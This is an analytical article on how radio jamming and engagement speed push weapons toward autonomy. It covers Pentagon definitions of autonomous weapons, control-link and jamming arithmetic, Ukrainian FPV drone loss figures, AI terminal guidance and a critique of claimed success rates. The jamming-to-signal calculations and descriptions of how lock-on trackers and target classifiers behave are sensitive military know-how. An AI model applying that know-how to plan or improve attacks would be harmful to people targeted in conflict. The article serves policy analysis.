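# How jamming and speed push weapons toward autonomy

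## What does a human control in a weapon, and what can a machine take over?

Autonomy in weapons means that a machine carries out part of an attack that a person would otherwise carry out. The machine may only steer, or it may do everything from searching for a target to striking it. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold it, and so do many scholars who oppose such weapons. Jamming and speed now push armed forces toward more autonomy. Jamming is the transmission of noise on a frequency so that a receiver can no longer make out the wanted signal, and it cuts drones off from the people flying them. Fast missiles, or many missiles at once, can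 arrive before anyone has decided how to respond.

How much control a human loses to jamming and speed depends on what the human controlled before, which is less obvious than it sounds.

### One strike, step by step

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small drone that a pilot steers by its live video, often into the target. In an example strike, an operator watching video from a reconnaissance drone circling over a road finds a shape under some trees. The crew looks again from another angle and identifies it as an army truck. There is a second truck farther along, but they choose the first because it is easier to reach. Their commander approves the attack. The pilot flies the FPV drone out and steers it down toward the truck. Until the last second or so, the pilot can still call off the attack by turning away, for example if a civilian car pulls up alongside. The FPV drone's video ends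 on impact, so the reconnaissance drone's operator checks the result and sees either a burning truck or a hole in the road next to it.

Several people share these seven jobs. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people to hit a target with one FPV drone: a pilot for each drone in the group, an operator on the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision.

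So the "human" in "human control" is usually a small crew, and the "control" is a string of separate decisions. An army can automate one of them and leave the rest alone. Software that draws a box around every vehicle in the video takes over some of the finding and touches nothing else. (Or almost nothing: a crew that sees twelve boxes may stop looking for a thirteenth vehicle.)

### Deciding live and deciding in advance

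The timing of a person's decision matters as much as whether a person decides at all. Under live control, a person decides during the attack, based on what the camera shows at that moment. The strictest form is per-shot approval, in which a person must confirm each engagement before it happens. Under prior authorisation, a person sets the area, time and target types in advance, and the machine engages within those limits.

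Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he described to Jordan Schneider a weapon whose attack is authorised in advance. It flies to an area, switches on its seeker and runs each image through a classifier trained on, for example, Russian tanks. It keeps checking images until the classifier labels one as a tank, then it attacks, and nobody can recall it.

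People still judged that Russian tanks were lawful targets, that the area held little else, and that the weapon worked well enough to send. But nobody decided to hit this particular tank at this moment, with that farmhouse beside it.

A person who authorises a weapon in advance relies on a forecast of what it will meet. For ten minutes over open sea, the forecast may be very good, and the officer who made it may understand the outcome better than an operator who presses "confirm" on a series of blurred pictures. For several hours in a town, the forecast may be close to worthless. Prior authorisation is therefore not always the weaker form of control. How much control it gives depends on how well the person knows the place and how tightly they set the limits.

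These arrangements are usually described by the human's place in relation to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has picked or confirmed the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks by itself and nobody can step in. These terms are useful but coarse, because they give one label to a weapon whose seven steps may all work differently. For example, if a pilot chooses a missile's target and nobody can call the missile back, there is a human in the loop before launch but not afterwards.

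### The Pentagon's definitions

American policy has more exact terms. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by what the operator does and ignores how sophisticated the machine is. Its three main categories are these:

- An autonomous weapon system, after someone has activated it, can pick its targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator".
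- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype of the autonomous weapon. Its design lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only those individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

The first definition has barely changed since the original 2012 policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) found only one difference, the removal of the word "human" before "operator", which matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person. A bigger change may be coming or may already have been made, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The wording used here is from January 2023.

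Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on what "select" means. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The group must be an actual one, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a model of tank. An officer who sends out a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model in a certain valley has therefore not selected a target, however carefully he chose the valley. The tank-hunting weapon with the classifier selects the target itself, so it is an autonomous weapon.

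In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person must select the target, but a machine may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. It may also provide terminal guidance, which is onboard steering over the last stretch to the target. In the truck strike, the machine could find and identify the truck and do the last part of the steering, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous as long as a person chose the truck.

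CSIS objects that people apply the definition only to the thing that flies. The selecting may happen elsewhere, in software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones, and that software ought to count as an autonomous weapon too. The point about location is fair, since nothing in the definition ties selection to the munition. But the proposal would bring in any software agent in the military whose actions can lead to destruction, which is a very large class. Lundgren and Wood already find the standard definition too broad for most purposes. It takes in missile interceptors and landmines, and by their reading even a chatbot that picks foreign users to influence and then posts messages at them. (The Pentagon avoids the landmine problem by excluding mines from the directive's scope.)

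### A missile, a drone and a ship's gun

Homing missiles appear in the directive as a class. FPV drones and ships' guns do not, so placing them takes some inference.

Horowitz explained to Schneider how a pilot uses a missile that homes on radar transmissions. The pilot believes that there is an enemy radar ahead and that it is a legitimate target, and presses the launch button. After a certain distance the missile's seeker switches on, detects a radar and guides the missile into it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, so if the radar is on the roof of a school, the missile hits the school. Horowitz nonetheless classes it as semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense treats "fire and forget" weapons the same way if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The category therefore depends partly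 on how the crew uses the missile. The same missile would seem to belong in one category when fired at a radar whose position the pilot knows, and in another when fired into a region where some radar may start transmitting. Lundgren and Wood put anti-radar missiles among the weapons that have met the standard definition of autonomy for decades. They and Horowitz agree about what the missile does but disagree about whether the pilot's belief before launch amounts to selecting the target.

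An ordinary FPV drone probably falls outside the directive, which exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand. The drone becomes semi-autonomous at lock-on, when the pilot assigns it an object to follow by itself. This is terminal guidance toward a selected target, because the machine takes over the steering after the pilot has found, identified and chosen, for example, a truck. The classification would change if the drone lost the truck and went after a different vehicle from a stored library of permitted targets, because the machine would then have selected the target, even though the two flights could look identical from outside.

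Of the three, the ship's gun is the clearest case of an autonomous weapon. The Phalanx is a radar-directed Gatling gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. When too many threats approach at once, Horowitz told Schneider, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. No person then selects the individual missiles, but if a sailor is watching and can stop the gun, it fits the operator-supervised category. By Horowitz's count, around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

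It is a little odd that the Department of Defense counts the missile that nobody can stop as less autonomous than the gun that a sailor can switch off. Its main distinction is whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. It considers whether a person can call off the attack only to distinguish one autonomous weapon from another. Someone worried mainly about weapons that cannot be stopped would classify these weapons differently.

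### Two pressures

Live control of a drone needs a control link, the radio or cable connection that carries an operator's commands to the weapon and its video back. CSIS calls this link the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share, because most of them crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. Without the link, the operator cannot steer the drone, switch it to a better target or call it off. Decisions made before the cut still stand, including the choice of target if the drone has already locked on. A force that wants the drone to hit anyway can make more decisions in advance, hand them to the machine, or find a link that the enemy cannot jam. Ukrainian units have tried all of these in some form.

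When warning time is short, a sailor beside a ship's gun has an excellent connection to it but too few seconds to choose and approve each target. A salvo, several missiles or drones launched so that they arrive close together, makes this worse, because under per-shot approval each decision has to wait for the one before it. The crew can still decide to switch the automatic mode on. On paper they can also switch it off, although a person who had no time to approve a shot may not have time to veto one either. Speed is also an argument for autonomy in attack, where it is measured as operational tempo, the rate at which a force finds targets, decides and acts. According to CSIS, human operators cannot process the volume of data or keep up the tempo that future unmanned forces will demand. That is a forecast, and the attacker partly sets its own deadline, which makes it less strict than the one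 imposed by an incoming missile.

Both pressures are older than drones. Radio carries poorly under water, so no one could steer a running torpedo by radio. During the Second World War, both Germany and the United States built torpedoes that homed on the noise of a ship's propellers instead. With anti-radar missiles, the problem is time and exposure, because the radar may be guiding missiles at the attacking aircraft and the pilot wants to fire and leave. In both cases the crew gave up steering the weapon, calling it off, and some of the choice of target, in exchange for hitting targets the weapon would otherwise have missed.

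### Does giving up control buy capability?

That history suggests that a force gains hits by handing decisions to machines, because every decision left to a person takes time or needs a link. On this view, human control and military capability are substitutes, and the best example is the jammed drone, which misses if its pilot stays in control to the end. The opposite view is that they are complements, meaning that control itself adds to what a weapon can do. A pilot who can call off an attack can avoid wasting the drone on a decoy or a wreck, or hitting a friendly vehicle that has strayed into view.

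Horowitz leans toward the second view, at least on reliability. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," he told Schneider, and unreliable or unsafe weapons by definition do not work well. That is a good reason to expect armies to test their weapons, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep a person in live control, because a reliable missile can still be impossible to recall. The White House also treats the two aims as compatible. Its memorandum orders faster adoption of military AI and requires that AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An operator can do neither while a drone is in the air without its link.

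The trade-off may also depend on which step the machine takes over. Letting it steer the last few hundred metres could produce more hits with little loss of human judgment, but many hits could be on the wrong things if the machine chooses the target.

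## How does jamming cut a pilot off from a drone?

The last few hundred metres are also where the control link is most likely to fail. An attacking drone flies away from its pilot and toward the defender, so the pilot's signal weakens as the defender's jamming grows stronger. When the drone reaches its target, the pilot may be 10 km away and the jammer just across a field.

### The ratio of jamming to signal

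A jammer does nothing to the pilot's transmitter. What matters is how strong its noise is, compared with the pilot's signal, at the drone's receiver. In free space, with no ground or obstacles, a radio signal spreads over an ever larger sphere, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. If the two transmitters have equal antennas, the textbook ratio is:

jamming / signal = (jammer power / controller power) × (distance to controller / distance to jammer)²

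Suppose the pilot's controller transmits with 1 watt from 10 km away, and a 10-watt jammer stands 300 m from the drone. The jammer has ten times the power, but most of its advantage comes from distance. The controller is 33 times as far from the drone, and signal strength falls with the square of distance, which accounts for a factor of about 1,100. The noise therefore arrives about 11,000 times as strong as the commands, or 40 decibels stronger (every 10 decibels is another factor of ten). To match the jammer by power alone, the pilot would need an 11-kilowatt transmitter, which would be hard to carry and easy to find.

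Some digital links keep working even when the noise is stronger than the signal. A link that tolerates 20 decibels works until the noise is 100 times as strong. With the pilot 10 km away, it fails about 3 km from the jammer. If the drone is flying straight from the pilot to the jammer, the pilot is closer at that moment, so the link lasts until about 2.5 km. At 100 km/h, the drone would then have more than a minute left to fly with nobody steering.

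Real protective bubbles are often much smaller, extending only 200 to 300 m from the jammer. Bandwidth is probably the main reason. The formula assumes that all the jammer's power lands on the narrow channel the drone is using, but a defender who doesn't know the channel has to spread the noise over many. If the jammer covers a band 100 times as wide as the channel, only a hundredth of its power falls on that channel. The bubble's radius scales with the square root of that power, so it shrinks from 3 km to 300 m.

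A pilot can reduce the jammer's effect by pointing a directional antenna at the drone, while a jammer that has to cover every approach sends most of its power where there is no drone. A ridge may also shield the drone from the jammer for most of the flight. Near the target, however, the pilot's signal usually meets more obstacles than the jammer's, because it has to cross 10 km of country and the jammer's only a few hundred metres.

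The smaller bubble fits what Ukrainian units describe. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri based partly on interviews in Ukraine, places the critical phase in the final few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often cuts the link. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 m in about 11 seconds. During this small part of the flight, the pilot sees the target best and has the last chance to turn away.

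The video is harder to jam from the same spot because it travels to a receiver next to the pilot. A jammer near the target is about as far from that receiver as the drone is, so it has no distance advantage. In the example, if the drone also transmits with 1 watt, the ratio falls from 11,000 to about 10. That can still ruin a fragile analogue picture. But if the picture survives, a pilot could watch a civilian car pull up beside the target and be unable to steer the drone away.

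### Losing the link without an enemy jammer

Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, calls the unreliable radio link by far the greatest obstacle to using these drones well. Besides facing enemy jamming, the team's drones began to lose their connection as they neared the ground, because obstacles got between them and an operator up to 10 km away. Some targets were out of reach because they were behind a hill or a tall building.

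At these distances, trees and buildings are usually a bigger problem than the curve of the earth. Over perfectly smooth ground, an operator whose antenna stands 2 m high has a radio line of sight to a drone 10 km away until it descends to about 1 m. At 20 km, the drone drops below the radio horizon at about 12 m. A row of trees 20 m tall just in front of a target hides everything behind it lower than about 20 m from a distant pilot at ground level.

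Pilots had a crude workaround for losing the link. They climbed, pointed the drone at the target and let inertia carry it the rest of the way after the link dropped. This can work against a truck, but Jajcay found that it greatly reduced precision against something the size of a doorway. It is also a very simple case of prior authorisation, since the pilot makes the final decision shortly before the link drops and cannot reverse it afterwards.

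A link can also be too slow. If video from a drone flying at 100 km/h arrives a tenth of a second late, the pilot sees the drone almost 3 m behind its real position. The pilot's command then takes time to travel back. Before interference cuts the link entirely, it makes this problem worse by delaying or dropping messages.

Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, measured how such gaps affect the path of a small wheeled robot by jamming its Wi-Fi for five seconds as it drove around a one-metre square. A robot with a second connection already open recovered in 0.14 seconds on average, and its path error was 79% smaller than that of a robot that had to log on again. A diving FPV drone operates in very different conditions from a slow robot a few metres from a jammer, but it has less time to correct an error.

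Pilots also lose drones to jamming by their own side. When Ukrainian jammers were about to go on, Jajcay's team usually got a warning and could not take off, sometimes for several hours. When no warning came, its drones fell out of the sky. Infantry with portable jammers often switched them on as soon as they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. Drones also interfered with each other. As many as a dozen teams might share a handful of frequencies, and two drones on the same channel usually led to a crash.

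The Russians had the same problem, since their jammers grounded their own drones as well. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, armies may have to coordinate jamming down to the platoon to avoid this. Armies therefore have a reason not to leave jammers on all the time, and a pilot's chance of getting through depends partly on whether anyone has switched one on.

### Jamming navigation, and faking it

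Jamming the control link cuts a weapon off from the person operating it, while jamming satellite navigation keeps the weapon from finding its position. Many weapons that rely on satellites have no pilot.

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach a drone. The satellites are about 20,000 km up, 2,000 times as far away as a jammer at 10 km. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so at equal transmitting power the jammer's signal would arrive four million times stronger. Satellite antennas aimed at the earth and receivers built for faint signals make up only part of that difference.

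The Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by satellite. Experts whom Kostiuk and colleagues interviewed said that Russian electronic warfare cut its accuracy from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Nobody steers an Excalibur after firing, so the jamming made most shells miss without removing any human decision.

Spoofing sends the receiver a false signal instead of noise, so that it calculates a wrong position. Designers can plan for a jammed receiver, which has no position to report, for example by having the weapon hold its last course, but a spoofed position looks like a correct one. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, better Russian antennas have made ordinary jamming of Russian satellite navigation largely ineffective, which has pushed electronic warfare toward spoofing and toward corrupted data that overloads the receiver. An operator with live video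 might notice that a drone is over the wrong town, but not if the link has been lost.

The FPV drones that Jajcay flew carried no satellite receiver. Their pilots navigated using their knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's instructions, so jamming satellite signals could not affect them directly. Satellite jamming matters more for drones that fly farther. Dimko Zhluktenko, who leads a Ukrainian surveillance drone team, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that relying on satellite navigation alone often fails under electronic interference, even with advanced antennas.

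### How many drones does jamming bring down?

The best-known estimate of Ukraine's drone losses is about 10,000 a month, from a May 2023 report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. The drone news site UAS Vision traced the figure to three unnamed Ukrainian officers interviewed that April and May. In the same report, RUSI found that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front, aimed mainly at drones.

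The estimate of 10,000 drones lost a month came from three officers and covered losses from every cause. Barajas and colleagues have since cited it as losses "predominantly due to jamming and GPS spoofing". That may be true, but an estimate of total losses doesn't show what caused most of them.

The total was in doubt even at the time. In August 2023 the head of Ukraine's state communications service, Yuri Shchyhol, gave a figure of 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, or about 1,300 a month. Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) compared the two figures but did not establish whether the think tank's was too high or the official's too low. The figures may also cover different things, since Shchyhol spoke only of reconnaissance drones.

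Either way, the figure is now out of date. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's drone use at more than 200,000 a month on average in 2025, so a loss of 10,000 a month would be about one in twenty.

Shares are more useful than totals, and Jajcay kept statistics on his team's sorties. His figures break down roughly as follows. The last row is calculated by subtraction and assumes that no sortie is counted twice.

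| What happened to the sortie | Share |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and detonated | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Hit the target, but the charge did not detonate | about 10% |
| Own side's jamming, without warning | about 3% |
| Interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Everything else, such as flat batteries, crashes and misses | about 10% |

Enemy jamming therefore accounts for a little over half of the failures, and jamming by both sides for about 60%. These figures come from one team using cheap analogue radios in a sector with some of the heaviest fighting on the front, and Jajcay does not say how many sorties he counted. He thinks the share lost to enemy jamming could have been lower, because commanders sometimes insisted on flying when jammers were almost certainly running.

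In another respect, the table understates the effect of jamming. The team declined some missions because of weather, technical faults or interference, and if these count as failures, the success rate drops to between 20 and 30%. For both rates to hold, the team must have declined between three in ten and just over half of all requests. Jajcay does not say how many of those refusals were due to jamming. Jamming that keeps a drone on the ground protects the drone's target as well as jamming that makes it crash, but it does not add to the count of drones lost.

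Other sources give much lower success rates. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that only 10 to 20% of strikes succeed under manual control. It attributes the failures to jamming and unskilled operators but doesn't give separate figures for each. The paper is based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials. Some of the people interviewed sell software meant to fix the problem, so the low figure warrants some caution.

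In EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*, a Russian commander of an anti-drone unit, call sign Turok, estimated that 10 in 100 drones reach their target. The headline attributes all the other losses to electronic warfare, but Turok blamed both jamming and differences in altitude, since a pilot who launches from low ground toward a hill loses the connection. He also has a strong incentive to make his unit look effective.

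A nine-in-ten failure rate appeared again in 2026, but for long-range strikes into Russia, where missiles and guns bring weapons down as well as jamming. *Меньше 10% украинских БпЛА могут пробить российскую оборону, пишет AP* (2026), the Ukrainian outlet Ракурс's summary of an Associated Press report, gives analysts' estimate that fewer than 10% of Ukrainian missiles and drones could get through Russian defences. The estimate gives no separate share for jamming.

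Ukraine's own reports on incoming drones have the same gap. On 30 September 2026 its air force said it had "shot down or jammed" 84% of Russia's jet-powered Shahed attack drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). That figure doesn't separate drones hit by missiles from drones that lost their way because of jamming.

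Jajcay's log is still the best guide to how much of the failure is due to jamming, but it is getting old. By November 2025, Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* had described jammers spreading along the front and pilots turning to onboard AI in response. In July 2026, the site Trench Art argued that AI terminal guidance had largely solved the problem that had disillusioned Jajcay. If so, the number of drones lost to jamming now understates how often jamming cuts pilots off, because a drone can steer itself to the target after its link fails.

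## What does terminal guidance take over, and how much does it help?

One morning in 2025, a Ukrainian drone pilot with the call sign Lipa attacked abandoned warehouses in Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team was working there. Another pilot had tried twice with ordinary FPV drones, and Russian jammers had stopped both. Lipa used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with onboard AI from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

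The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes the attack. With the drone high above the village, Lipa aimed one of its cameras at a building. His navigator, Bober, compared the picture with a digital map and agreed that this was the target. Lipa locked on, flipped a switch and let the drone go. It lost its link on the way down but kept correcting its heading and speed, and exploded against an outside wall. The two men knew this because another drone was filming. Nobody could tell whether the explosion had hurt any Russians, but Lipa expected the team to move.

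People found this target, identified it, chose it and decided to attack. The machine took over only the steering. Jamming then prevented people from calling off the attack. It would have done the same with an ordinary drone, but an ordinary drone would probably have crashed.

Terminal guidance works only if the pilot locks on to the target before jamming cuts the link. With a small jammer, that means locking on from more than 200 to 300 m away. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes a guidance module called Underdog that fits on other companies' drones. Early versions could take control 400 m from the target, and by the summer of 2025 new software had extended this to 2,000 m.

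Some jamming reaches much farther. A March 2025 CSIS study describes a simpler function for this in VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems. The pilot switches on a kind of cruise control, the drone holds its height, speed and direction across the jammed zone, and the pilot takes over again on the far side. Nobody has picked a target yet, so the pilot loses some time but still makes all the decisions.

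### Following a patch or recognising a truck

A drone can hold on to a target in two different ways. In the simpler one, the software stores the small patch of image under the pilot's cursor at lock-on as a pattern of light and dark. It searches each new video frame for the area that best matches the pattern and steers to keep that area in the centre. Because the target's image grows and turns as the drone approaches, the software has to keep updating the pattern. It needs no information about what the pattern shows, so it can lock on to a bush as easily as a tank. During a NORDA demonstration, the test pilot swung his drone around until the cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, and the option to lock on to the van briefly appeared on the screen.

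The other way is to recognise a class of object. Developers train a neural network on many labelled pictures, and the network draws a box around anything in the video that resembles, for example, a truck. If the truck passes behind a tree, the network can find it again, whereas a patch tracker might drift onto a shadow. Many products seem to combine the two methods. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that the makers of his system had trained it on motorcycles, cars and so on, so if he aimed roughly at a car, the system would adjust to it.

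Only recognition can lead to a machine choosing its own targets. A patch tracker has nothing to follow until somebody gives it a patch. A recogniser carries a description of its targets from take-off, so it can find one that no person has seen. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report from October 2026, quotes a speaker who says that you may not see the target at all while the AI is already boxing it from a kilometre away. If a pilot then accepts or rejects the box, a person still selects the target. If the drone has a rule to attack the box with the highest score, nobody does. The Bumblebee can already work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). (Torpedoes that homed on propeller noise got this far without cameras, because the noise was a crude description of a class.)

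Recognising an object's class doesn't establish that it is a lawful target. ZIR, another Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, artillery and infantry. A Ukrainian drone commander told CEPA that Russian infantry near the front now usually travel by motorcycle or quad bike. This gives the military a reason to include civilian vehicles, but classifying a vehicle as a motorcycle doesn't show whether its rider is a soldier or a civilian.

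### What the pilot gives up

If the link holds after lock-on, the pilot gives up very little control. VGI-9 lets the pilot nudge the drone toward a weaker part of a tank. In the NORDA demonstration, which took place without jamming, the test pilot let go of the controls while the drone dived at a moving car, then took over again just before it hit. But armies buy this technology for attacks in which they expect the link to fail. Once it fails, the pilot can neither correct the aim nor turn the drone away.

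Losing the link matters more the longer the drone flies without it. At 100 km/h, a drone that loses its link 300 m from the target is beyond recall for about 11 seconds. If the pilot locks on at 2,000 m and the link fails at once, the drone is beyond recall for 72 seconds. In that time, a target truck moving at 40 km/h could drive 800 m and enter a village, or a person 100 m away could walk up to the target.

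Locking on earlier also means the pilot chooses the target with a worse view of it. A truck looks one-fifth as wide at 2,000 m as it does at 400 m. Some systems enlarge the target in a corner of the screen, but this adds no detail unless the camera has optical zoom. A pilot who kept control would get a better look in the last few seconds, and might then recognize an inflatable decoy.

The pilot may never learn what the drone hit. In Reuters' *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* (November 2024), NORDA's chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, said that crews could not always confirm strikes visually because of heavy jamming around valuable targets. He was sure of three destroyed tanks and many hits on supply targets.

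Success rates are hard to measure because crews don't always learn whether a drone hit its target. Suppose that out of 100 guided drones, crews confirm 50 hits and 20 misses and never find out about the other 30. The true success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Counting only the confirmed cases gives about 71%.

### From eight or nine drones to one or two

The most detailed source on how much guidance helps is a CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar. She reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10 to 20% under manual control to around 70 to 80%, and that crews can often reach their objective with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that these success rates were correct. Front-line operators in the same study say that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success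 rate of only 10 to 15%, while highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50%.

If each drone has the same probability *p* of hitting, independent of the others, a crew needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. A commander who wants to be fairly sure of a hit needs more. The last column of this table gives the number of drones *n* at which the chance of at least one hit, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, reaches 90%.

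| Type of mission | Success rate *p* | Drones per hit, 1/*p* | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV mission | 10–15% | 7–10 | 15–22 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 4–7 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | 2 |

The "eight or nine" drones correspond to a success rate of 11 to 12.5%, near the bottom of CSIS's range for manual control. CSIS also says that guidance makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only the top of that range. A strike becomes 3.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed if the rate rises from 20% to 70 or 80%, but 7 to 8 times as likely if it starts at 10%. For a highly skilled pilot, success becomes only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely. Guidance therefore saves five to nine drones per hit for an ordinary crew, and about one or two at most for an excellent one.

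The formula treats attempts as independent, but two drones that fly into the same jammer fail for the same reason, as happened at Borysivka. Suppose that half of all targets have no jammer and a drone hits them 28% of the time, while the other half have one and a drone hits them 2% of the time. The average success rate is 15%, so the formula gives about 7 drones per target. But the unprotected targets take an average of 3.6 drones each and the protected ones take 50, for an overall average of 27. No crew would send 50 drones, so the protected targets would mostly survive. Guidance may be worth more against those targets than the averages suggest. Vovchuk told Reuters that his company's system made it worthwhile to attack targets that had previously cost too much to hit.

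### Where does the 80% come from?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial in which the same crews attacked the same kinds of targets with guidance switched on and off. CSIS's numbers are estimates from interviews, some of them with sellers of guidance systems. CSIS also doesn't say which drones its success rates include. If the manual rate includes every drone launched but the guided rate includes only drones that reached lock-on, the comparison overstates the benefit of guidance. For example, if 70% of guided drones reached lock-on and 75% of those hit, only about 53% of launches would succeed.

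The 80% figure also began as a forecast. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to 30–50%, and to as low as 10% for new pilots, and predicted that AI-operated drones could reach around 80%. In October 2025, Kirichenko (2025) wrote for the US Army War College that AI had raised FPV accuracy from 30–50% to around 80%. Those numbers are the official's baseline and prediction, and repeating them isn't evidence that the prediction came true, though it may have.

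Manufacturers' claims vary. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, quoted by DroneXL (2026), gives a direct-hit rate of over 70%. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian guidance company The Fourth Law, says his product makes FPV drones two to three times as effective, according to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua. That would raise a success rate of 10 to 20% to between 20 and 60%.

Jajcay, who has no product to sell, kept a log of his team's sorties that allows a rough check. Jamming or interference from other drones caused about 37% of the sorties to fail. If guidance had rescued all of these, and they had then done as well as the rest, the share that hit and detonated would have risen from 43% to about 68%, and the share that hit at all, including duds, from 53% to about 84%. So a hit rate of 80% is believable for a competent team. But both shares would be only about 1.6 times what they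 were, and this assumes that guidance rescues even the drones that lose their link before the pilot has found a target.

To get from 10 or 20% to 70 or 80%, guidance would have to fix more than jamming, unless jamming was much worse elsewhere. CSIS says guidance does help with other problems. FPV drones are hard to fly, moving targets are hard to hit, and good pilots are scarce, whereas a soldier can learn to use the autonomous functions in between half an hour and a day. CSIS also reports video delays of two to three seconds, which seems very long for a direct radio link and may refer to relayed video. With a two-second delay, a truck moving at 40 km/h is 22 m from where the pilot sees it. Onboard software avoids most of this delay because it doesn't have to send video to the pilot and wait for commands.

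These gains have little to do with jamming. Even with a perfect control link, an army with too few good pilots would have a reason to automate the last part of the steering.

The data for a better answer may exist. Ukrainian troops recorded 1.8 million mission results in the military's DELTA system in September 2026, according to *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026). Comparing hit rates by type of guidance would be far more informative than more interviews, although an analyst would have to allow for commanders sending guided drones against harder targets. The Pentagon has also been running drone competitions and now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the top vendors, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). But a ranking of vendors cannot isolate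 the effect of guidance unless someone flies the same drone with and without it.

Ukraine's totals for 2025 allow a crude estimate of the baseline. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* gives 819,737 successful, video-confirmed strikes by FPV and bomber drones that year. Ukraine's forces expected to receive about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. That is about 27 strikes for every 100 FPV drones expected. Bombers inflate the figure because they are reused, while drones in storage or used up in training lower it.

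Russian drones may do worse. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps says in *Vadym Pliasov on Digitalization and Technology at Radio NV* (2025) that 90 to 95% of Russian FPV attacks in its area fail, out of up to 400 a day, though the corps is assessing its own defences. If success rates without guidance can range from 5 to 50%, a claim that guidance makes drones "four times better" means little without the starting rate.

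### Puddles, trees and weak spots

Technicians who work with AI-enhanced weapons told The New York Times that these weapons tend to be brittle, limited and less accurate than ones under skilled human control. This seems to contradict figures from CSIS, in which guidance far outperforms even the best pilots.

They may mean different things by accuracy. CSIS says that crews expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily the most vulnerable point. Suppose a skilled pilot hits a tank 40% of the time and destroys it with 80% of those hits, while a guided drone hits 75% of the time but destroys it with only 40% of its hits. The guided drones then hit almost twice as often, but the pilot destroys slightly more tanks, 32 per 100 drones against 30. Almost any hit is enough against an unarmoured van, which may be part of the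 reason AI-guided drones have done so much damage to Russian supply convoys since the spring of 2026.

AI-assisted targeting also often fails in cluttered surroundings, according to Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade. He told CEPA that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes the glint of a puddle for a vehicle, so operators have to double-check automatic locks. At the time, according to CEPA, simpler drones that trail a fibre-optic cable still dominated the battlefield. NORDA's demonstration avoided most of these difficulties because it took place in daylight, with one slow car and no branches or power lines in the way.

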